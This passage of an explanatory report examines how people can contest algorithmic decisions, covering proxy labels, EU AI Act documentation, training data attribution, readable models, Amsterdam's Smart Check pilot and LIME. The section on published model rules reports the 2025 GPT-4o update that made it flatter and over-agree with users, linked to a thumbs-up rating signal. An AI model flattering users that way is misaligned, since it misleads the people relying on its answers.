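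The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The results for the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score were as follows:

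| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but that model captured less of the hospital's spending. The hospital and its patients should decide whether a programme aims to save money or reach the sickest people, but the developer had already made that decision by choosing which database column to use as the label.

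The doctors saw additional information from the patients' records but did little to correct the result. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random enrolment at the same rates within each score band would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. That is plausible, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether telling the doctors about the label would have changed their decisions.

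The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, so the problem was not limited to one hospital. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost. This reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues see a similar problem in policing, where algorithms predict recorded crime and the records partly reflect which groups the police watch most closely. This resembles the benefits office's problem with tip-offs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question that would catch both problems: whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for what people need. An official can ask this without knowing statistics, as long as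 someone has disclosed the label.

### From the data to the threshold

The inputs can mislead as well. Suppose investigators used to record shared households during home visits, and only made those visits when they already suspected something. In the old files, H = 1 would partly mean that an investigator had been suspicious. In new claims, H comes from the application form and means only that the claimant has flatmates. An official who checks the form will find the record correct and see no reason to doubt the score. To challenge it, the official would need to know who recorded each input, when and why.

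The objective is the quantity that training tries to minimise, usually some total of the model's errors. It can treat one kind of error as worse than another. Suppose the office counts one missed irregularity as being as bad as k needless investigations. If a share p of the claims in a group contain irregularities, referring the whole group is worthwhile when

kp > 1 − p

Referring movers in shared households is worthwhile for any k above 0.67 at the recorded rate of 60 per cent, but only for k above 8.5 at the true rate of 10.5 per cent. Someone has to choose k, the number of people the office may investigate needlessly to catch one error, and officials may well disagree with the choice. But if the value appears only in the training code, they won't know that anyone chose it.

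Developers usually train several models and keep the one that does best on files they held back from training. In the benefits office, those files came from the same investigations as the training files, so a model that has learned the pattern of tip-offs will do well on them. A high accuracy figure therefore means little unless officials know how the office selected the test cases. They should also know which models the developer rejected, because two models can fit the old files about equally well and still give different results for a particular claimant.

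The threshold can change which facts matter. At the current threshold of 50, late reports never decide a referral. If the office lowered it to 40, it would also refer movers who don't share a household but have reported late. If it raised the threshold to 60, only a score of 70 would lead to a referral, and a mover in a shared household could avoid one by reporting on time. A manager might choose any of these thresholds because of how many investigators are available that year. The formula would be the same in all three cases, so an official given only the weights could not tell a claimant what had made the difference.

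Updates can make an earlier mistake permanent. Suppose the office retrains the model next year using only the investigations that the model triggered. A and H would both be 1 in every new file. With no other claimants for comparison, the developer could not estimate how much risk those two facts add and would have to keep the old 30 points or guess. The office can prevent this by investigating a small random sample of claims that score below 50. Officials also need a dated record of every change to the weights, the threshold and the input data. The European and French rulings against systems that change their own criteria do not by themselves ensure that anyone keeps such a record.

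### Documents about training

Several kinds of document can carry this information, but they have different readers:

| Document | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | One dataset: its purpose, contents, collection, labelling and suitable uses | Whoever receives it from the dataset's creator; often public |
| Model card | One model: its intended use, data, test results and limitations | Whoever receives it from the developer; often public |
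| AI Act, Annex IV documentation | A high-risk system: design choices, objective, data selection, labelling, tests and later changes | National authorities |
| AI Act, public summary of training content | A general-purpose model: the types and main sources of its data | Anyone |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards. Both are voluntary. An honest datasheet for the investigation files would mention the tip-offs, because it has to describe how the creators selected the cases. A model card might not, even if it gave separate accuracy figures for movers in shared households, because those figures would be based on the same labels.

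Many developers do not fill in even these short documents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which only 44.2 per cent of models had a card. The cards varied widely in structure and content.

Annex IV requires the provider to describe much more, including what it designed the system to optimise, the assumptions behind its main design choices, where the data came from, how it selected and labelled them, and how it tested the result. Under Article 10, the provider must also consider what the data are supposed to measure. The hospital algorithm's developer should have asked this about cost. A complete file for the benefits model would give an official nearly everything needed to challenge the 30 points.

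However, neither the official nor the claimant has a right to see this file. The provider must keep it for ten years and show it to national authorities on request, but the office receives only the instructions for use, which are much less detailed. This duty, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, does not apply yet, so it is too early to know how complete these files will be.

The public summary of training content is the only one of these documents that the Act requires providers to publish. The requirement covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, so it does not apply to the benefits formula. Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary that follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began in August 2025 for new models,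 and providers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller projects and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33 and 25 per cent. In response to the template's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled this document as its official summary, so the low scores may be a poor guide to its eventual compliance.

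More summaries existed by the time enforcement began, but they were hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that its researchers found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. The blogger Maynard, who keeps a separate dataset, had counted only eleven models from seven providers that used the official template, and listed Anthropic and Mistral as missing. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not taken part in informal talks. The lab's later page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 summaries and reports that they still contain vague and incomplete information.

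Even a perfect summary would be of limited use to someone challenging a decision. The scores measure how well a provider completed the template, and the template requires little detail about some data. Bria AI, for example, received an A for usefulness with a summary that mostly states that it trained its model on licensed material. The template covers sources of content and some of the processing, mainly so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. It does not cover the training objective or how people rated the model's answers. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not audit the content itself. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) points out that the AI Office's ordinary complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models,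 so members of the public cannot use it to report a bad summary.

### Tracing an output to training examples

None of these documents links a particular output to particular training examples. Researchers call the search for such links training data attribution. The obvious method is to remove one example, train the model again and see whether the output changes. A developer could refit the benefits formula in seconds without any of the 100 tip-off files and see how many of the 30 points remained.

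A large language model learns from billions of passages, and a developer cannot retrain it once for each. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions (2025)* describes the usual alternative, which comes from statistics. An influence function estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly less. It first estimates how the model's parameters would shift, and then how that shift would change the model's error on the case in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

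I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is a training example, and z′ is the case whose output we want to explain.
- θ\* is the list of the model's parameters after training.
- L(θ\*, z) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on z with those parameters.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
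- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around θ\*. With n training examples z₁ to zₙ, it is H = (1/n) Σ ∇²L(θ\*, zᵢ). Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into a shift in the parameters.

A positive result means that the error on z′ would grow without z, so z supported the model's answer. Dividing the result by n gives the estimated size of that increase.

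For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is the estimated rate of irregularities among the 100 movers whom the office investigated. The loss on each file is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 if the file has an irregularity and 0 if not. Since 60 files had irregularities, training gives θ\* = 0.6. The gradient is θ\* − y and H is 1. For both a new claim with an irregularity and a training file with one, the gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The influence of that file is therefore (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16, and removing it should raise the loss on the new claim by 0.16/100 = 0.0016. Retraining on the other 99 files gives θ = 59/99, and the loss does rise by about 0.0016.

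The estimate is much harder to compute for a large model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers replace it with simpler approximations or, in the crudest method, leave it out. Checking the answers also takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence? (2026)* used about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time to validate its attributions by retraining.

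The theory is also shaky for neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in practice. The effect of removing one example also depends heavily on chance events during training, and removing examples one at a time can miss the effect of removing a whole group.

To test how well the influence function works, the researchers trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the text for some models, and for others they removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full text had learned the pattern or fact, they knew roughly which sentences had taught it. They then checked whether those sentences were among the ten that the influence function ranked highest.

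The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, although a simple keyword search found relevant sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35 per cent in one collection of texts and 26 per cent in another. Many of the other sentences were related to the fact that was tested. If the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, for example, a related sentence might mention Paris but not France. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers compared each correct sentence with an incorrect version, which someone investigating a real output may not have.

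The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, but earlier results for larger ones are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. This may be partly because a model can learn a fact from many indirect hints. But a person affected by a false statement could not rely on such a ranking to show that a particular false article caused it.

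*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods (2026)* warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claim. A provider could do this to deny that disputed data mattered, or a claimant's expert could do it to argue that the data did matter. An auditor should therefore ask which methods each side tried.

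A more basic limit for the benefits office is that attribution ranks only the examples in the training data. It can therefore identify the 60 tip-off files that raised the score, but not the 900 claims that nobody investigated, which would show that the score is wrong.

### Published rules for language models

Developers of language models often publish the behaviour they intend. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models. These documents describe, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict, what it should refuse to do and how it should treat uncertain facts. They help anyone who wants to object to an output. If a benefits official asks a model to summarise a claim and the model invents a late report, the official can point to a published rule on honesty without knowing why the model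 broke it.

Written rules influence training indirectly. In an early method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles, and the developers trained it on the improved answers. In a further stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developers used its choices as a training signal. They still adjusted the parameters through examples and ratings, and did not write the principles into the model as rules that it has to apply.

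A published specification can therefore disclose only the criteria the developer intended, not those the model learned. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its Model Spec already had a rule against this behaviour. OpenAI later attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Someone who had read only the specification would have expected the opposite behaviour, but might have predicted the flattery if they had also known about the new signal.

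The benefits office could make the same mistake with its formula. It could publish a policy of treating all households equally, and mean it, while the model kept adding 30 points for movers in shared households.

### Who holds the records

The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the records it needs. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes AI-assisted decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software and human interventions, which several organisations may control. In the benefits case, the claimant would ask the office for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. The office knows the claimant's inputs and what its officials did. Its supplier knows how it chose the label and the objective. If a language model extracts facts from claimants' letters, a third organisation holds that model's training records.

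The Act mostly helps developers get information from other developers. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must generally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information the provider needs to comply. The developer of a general-purpose model must give technical documentation to companies that build systems on it, and those companies have their own complaints channel at the Commission. An office that only uses the finished system does not have these protections. Unless its contract says otherwise, it may have no way to find out about the tip-offs, and so no way to tell the claimant about them. A duty to describe the training data, such as Canada's or South Korea's, does not help much if the organisation with that duty never received the description.

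Some of the evidence may not exist. Jankov and Piernot report that organisations often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, configuration or thresholds. They add that suppliers update or replace the models they host, so a system may behave differently in autumn than it did when tested in spring.

The benefits model is a small formula, so the office could close this gap by storing its four weights and threshold with every score. If the office uses a language model hosted by another company, it can store the version number and its own settings, but not the model itself. Once the supplier withdraws that version, the office may be unable to reproduce the output the claimant is disputing.

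## Models simple enough to read, and their accuracy

The benefits model is small enough for an official to check any of its scores by hand. Models fitted to real data rarely turn out this small by accident, so before training, developers who want a readable model usually restrict it to a point score, a short set of rules or a sum of simple curves.

### Point scores

A point score gives each relevant fact a small whole number and adds the numbers up. Doctors have devised hundreds of these scores by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced from data. It estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. The score adds one point for each of three facts about earlier arrests, such as having had at least two. It also adds a point if the prisoner is 18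 to 24 on release, and subtracts one if the prisoner is 40 or older.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − s)), where s is the score, so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. An official can use the table without knowing the formula. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1 per cent. If one of those arrests belongs to someone else with the same name, the score falls to 1 and the estimated risk to 50 per cent. The official can also see what the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the latest offence, and consider it separately.

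RiskSLIM chooses the points by minimising

average prediction error + λ × number of facts used

where the points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10. The developer sets λ, the amount of accuracy worth giving up to have one fact fewer. This is a hard search, because 20 candidate facts allow 21²⁰ different scores, or about 3 followed by 26 zeros. A developer could instead round the weights of an ordinary regression, but Rudin reports that this tends to produce less accurate scores.

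### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. This list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

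On the same data, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 facts about each person. Using fewer facts also reduces data-entry mistakes, which matters even if nobody reads the model. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent for a form with three. Rudin also thinks that people could read COMPAS if its owner published it, so the obstacle may be commercial secrecy rather than complex mathematics.

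A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The benefits office could replace its formula with a tree that checks whether the claimant has recently moved and, if so, whether the claimant shares a household. The office would refer the claim if both answers are yes. This tree produces the same referrals as the formula at the current threshold, and no official who uses it could think that late reports matter. But the tree doesn't rank the claims, so if the office wanted to lower its threshold to 40, it could not use the tree to choose which claims to add.

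Older algorithms for building decision trees choose one question at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin notes that they may use 200 questions where five would be as accurate. Small changes in the training data can also produce a completely different tree, so officials who had learned last year's questions might have to learn a new set.

A decision made with a long set of rules can still have a short explanation. A lender might have hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of late payments. Rudin suggests showing applicants only one ground that applies to them. That would explain the refusal but may not be enough to contest it, because an applicant who disproves that ground could still be refused on another. The refusal letter should therefore list every ground that applied.

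### Additive models

An additive model has one curve for each input and adds up their heights:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here b is a constant, p is the number of inputs, and f₁ is the curve for the input x₁. If the benefits office recorded how many days late a report was, that input's curve might stay at zero for the first week, climb to 20 points by day 30 and then level off. An official would read the height of each curve at the claimant's values and add the heights. An auditor could look for odd shapes, such as a sudden jump at exactly 14 days, which might come from an old office rule that sent such files to an investigator.

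An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that learns its curves through boosting. Boosting builds a long series of small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. In ordinary boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, one tree may use several inputs, and nobody can untangle the effects of thousands of such trees. An EBM learns its curves from trees that each use only one input, and it goes through the inputs in turn. All the trees for an input can then be added up into a single curve.

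This restriction has a cost whenever the effect of one input depends on another. In the benefits formula, a recent move adds 10 points for a claimant who does not share a household and 40 for one who does. A purely additive model must add the same number of points in both cases. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error is

g = 2.5 + 20L + 25A + 15H

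| Recent move | Shared household | Original, no late reports | Additive, no late reports | Original, late reports | Additive, late reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 2.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| no | yes | 10 | 17.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
| yes | no | 20 | 27.5 | 40 | 47.5 |
| yes | yes | 50 | 42.5 | 70 | 62.5 |

Every score from the additive model is wrong by 7.5 points. At a threshold of 50, the model no longer refers movers in shared households who report on time. Lowering the threshold to 42.5 would include them again, but it would also add late reporters who have moved and do not share a household.

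A developer who only needs the same referrals can use 20L + 25A + 25H, which matches the original decisions at a threshold of 50. However, this model adds 25 points for a shared household even if the claimant has not moved, while the original adds none in that case. An official who read it would misunderstand the original criteria, and the two models would make different referrals if the office lowered the threshold to 40.

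EBMs can avoid this problem by adding a small table for selected pairs of inputs. For A and H the table has four cells, which an official can still read. But 15 inputs form 105 pairs, so the developer has to keep only a few. The official must also read the table together with the curves, because different combinations of the two can produce the same scores. For example, the curve can give 10 points for a move and the table can add 30 if the household is shared, or the curve can give 40 points and the table can subtract 30 if the household is not shared. Someone who looked only at the curve for moving would see 10 points in one version and 40 in the other.

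### Does accuracy require opacity?

Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim mainly concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful attribute, such as age or income. She writes that complex models often do no better than simple ones on such data when the inputs are well prepared.

In one of her own projects, which predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

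To explain why this might happen often, Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set contains all models that fit the same data about equally well. If L(f) is the error of model f, f\* is the best model and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept, the set contains every f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε

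The benefits formula, the tree with two questions and 20L + 25A + 25H all refer the same claims, so at the current threshold they make the same errors and belong to the same set. According to Rudin, limited data often cannot distinguish between many different models. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler function could closely approximate, so it may also contain a simple model.

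This makes accurate simple models plausible but does not prove they exist for any particular task. A Rashomon set could be large and contain only complicated models, and it tends to shrink as more data rule out some models. Models in the set can also disagree about an individual (predictive multiplicity), which may give that person grounds to contest the decision.

More recent benchmarks are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It ranked the models by Elo, a rating system from chess, with the rating of a random forest (an average of many trees) on default settings fixed at 1,000. The table shows an EBM and some competing models.

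| Model | Type | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Average gap to the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | additive | 1,202 | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | many trees | 1,000 | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,229 | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,206 | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,432 | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,246 | 1,569 | 6.4% |

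With default settings, the EBM was about as good as LightGBM and XGBoost. When the researchers tried up to 200 other settings and combined the resulting models, every rival in the table except CatBoost improved more than the EBM. LightGBM then led the EBM by 240 points, which means it should beat the EBM on about 80 per cent of datasets.

Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much, so the last column is more useful to an office. It shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was, on average, than the listed method's. For yes-or-no predictions, the researchers measured error as 1 minus the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, a 14.4 per cent lower error corresponds to an AUC of about 0.914. Out of 1,000 pairs of claims, each with one irregular claim and one without an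 irregularity, the best method would put about 14 more in the right order than the EBM. No single method is the best on every dataset, and even RealMLP was 6.4 per cent behind on average.

*TabArena* does not settle the dispute with Rudin. Erickson and colleagues used fixed datasets and did not improve the inputs, the step where Rudin expects readability to help most. Some of the researchers had also helped develop RealMLP or another competing model. But the comparison is much broader than Rudin's examples, several of which come from her own work. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls EBMs competitive with XGBoost and random forests, but relies on a few widely used datasets, such as one on American incomes.

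The strongest new competitors are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables. The user supplies a table of past cases, and the network predicts outcomes for new cases without further training. In *TabArena*, one such model, TabPFNv2, was clearly ahead on the 33 datasets small enough for it, which had at most 10,000 training cases. Many public authorities have datasets of this size.

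*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults, the same field as the FICO competition. But XGBoost and CatBoost are boosted trees, which are themselves opaque, so we cannot tell from these results how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing an additive model.

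Rudin's claim that accuracy does not always require opacity therefore stands, but a readable model may still be less accurate than the best alternative, so an office has to compare them on its own data. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate a readable model would be. This would cost little compared with the rest of the project, and the office could then rely on measured accuracy instead of a general argument.

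The number would still depend on the label, since a complex model might beat the benefits formula only by predicting tip-offs more precisely.

### Images, speech and free text

Rudin's argument about simple models does not carry over to data whose individual inputs mean nothing. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no one can say what a higher value for any one of them should mean. If the camera moves slightly, almost all of them change, although the picture still shows the same bird. An additive model would need a curve for each number and could not recognise a beak. Sound recordings pose the same problem. Words have meanings, but these depend on context. "I have not moved" and "I have moved, not my sister" share most of their words but should lead to different values of A.

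Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, and that deep learning performs much better on images. She hopes to make the networks themselves more readable. One design compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not why it scored two throats as similar, because a neural network still calculates the similarity.

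### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a readable model in a setting much like the invented benefits office. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a choice caseworkers had been making by hand. Investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. In more than half of cases they found nothing wrong.

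City officials knew that such projects could go badly wrong. A national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents who claimed childcare benefits. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam had used a welfare fraud model with 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 inputs because people could more easily see how it reached a score. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes the algorithm as making clear which data led to each label. The inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

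A council of benefit recipients and their representatives examined the plan. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to the use of birth year, among other things, and the developers removed inputs that might discriminate. The council's main advice, in March 2022, was to stop the project, arguing that it infringed applicants' rights in order to find a small number of irregularities, but the city went ahead.

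The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found in its later audit that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do. They were biased too, but were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

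How unfair a model looks depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

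By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. If two groups differ in the share of people who need investigation, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise the first, third and last measures at once. These figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants had the label "investigation worthy". If that difference partly reflected bias in the staff's judgments, the fairness tests would contain the same bias, because they used those judgments as the correct answers.

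The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden all groups equally. It reweighted the training data, giving more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others among cases labelled "investigation worthy", and doing the opposite among the remaining cases. After retraining, the gap between nationalities in this share almost disappeared. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and parents who cared for children full-time fared worse.

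The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The investigation reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

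The city gives a different account. It says on its research platform that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the individual cases, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. The journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly. That would weaken both sides' claims about whether the model beat the caseworkers.

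In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased.

In Amsterdam, readability let the benefit recipients object to particular inputs while the city could still remove them, and it let the journalists invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. But the city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, not by reading the curves. Nationality was not an input, so no curve showed it, and a curve for the number of addresses might look reasonable.

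Even an official who perfectly understood all 15 curves could not have used them to find the problems in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, because so many of the training cases had been suspicious, and considers this easy to fix. It has no simple explanation for why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed, or the reweighting may have fitted the old cases too closely, and an official could not have determined which from the curves.

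### Where reading stops helping

Smart Check had few inputs for a model of its kind, but even its 15 curves are more than a person can keep in mind at once. Rudin cites the finding that the limit is about seven things, give or take two. A 315-input model like Rotterdam's could take additive form, and each curve might be clear. But an official would have to add up 315 numbers to check a single score, and 49,455 pairs of inputs might interact. The official could still look up the largest contributions to a claimant's score, which is useful for finding a false entry, but would still not know the decision criteria.

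A developer can shorten a model by combining inputs, but this may only move the difficulty into the combined input. For example, the benefits office could buy a "residential stability index" and refer every claim with an index below 0.37. This rule is short, but if another model calculated the index from address records, energy use and phone contracts, neither the official nor the claimant could check it or say what 0.37 meant. A readable formula has the same problem if its input A is set to 1 whenever a language model infers from claimants' letters that they have moved.

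People can also read a rule without seeing that it was learned from a bad label. "Refer anyone who has moved and shares a household" is clear, and may even sound like common sense to an official who has seen fraud in shared flats, but it still comes from the old tip-offs. Rudin mentions a score from 1928, simple enough for anyone to read, that helped to predict which prisoners would violate parole. It gave points for being a "recent immigrant".

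## Explaining a complex model's output: attributions and counterfactuals

An office that uses a neural network or thousands of boosted trees has no formula an official could read. It can still change a claim's inputs, run the model again and see how the score changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are three common techniques that build post hoc explanations this way, and they work on almost any model.

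To see what they produce, suppose the benefits formula is hidden. An official can enter values for late reports (L), a recent change of address (A) and a shared household (H), but sees only the score. The claimant still has L = A = H = 1 and a score of 70, and the office still refers claims that score 50 or more. We know the formula, so we can check each explanation against it.

### LIME: a simple copy of the model around one case

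LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Break the case into parts that a person can understand and that can be present or absent, such as the words of a letter or patches of a photograph. In the benefits office, these are the three facts.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some of these parts at random.
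3. Run the complex model f on every copy z and record its output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Copies that differ more count for less.
5. Fit a linear model g with at most K terms to these outputs by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Three facts allow only eight copies, so we can use each copy once. If the neighbourhood is so wide that all eight count equally, LIME gives A 25 points, L 20 and H 15. If a copy loses three quarters of its weight for each fact removed, LIME gives A 34, H 24 and L 20. Late reports (L) drop from second place to last, although the model and the claimant are the same. The claim doesn't determine the right value of σ, so somebody has to choose it.

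The limit K can be more misleading. With equal weights and K = 2, LIME keeps A and L and omits H. The claimant would then read about the late reports, which did not affect the referral, but not about the shared household, which did.

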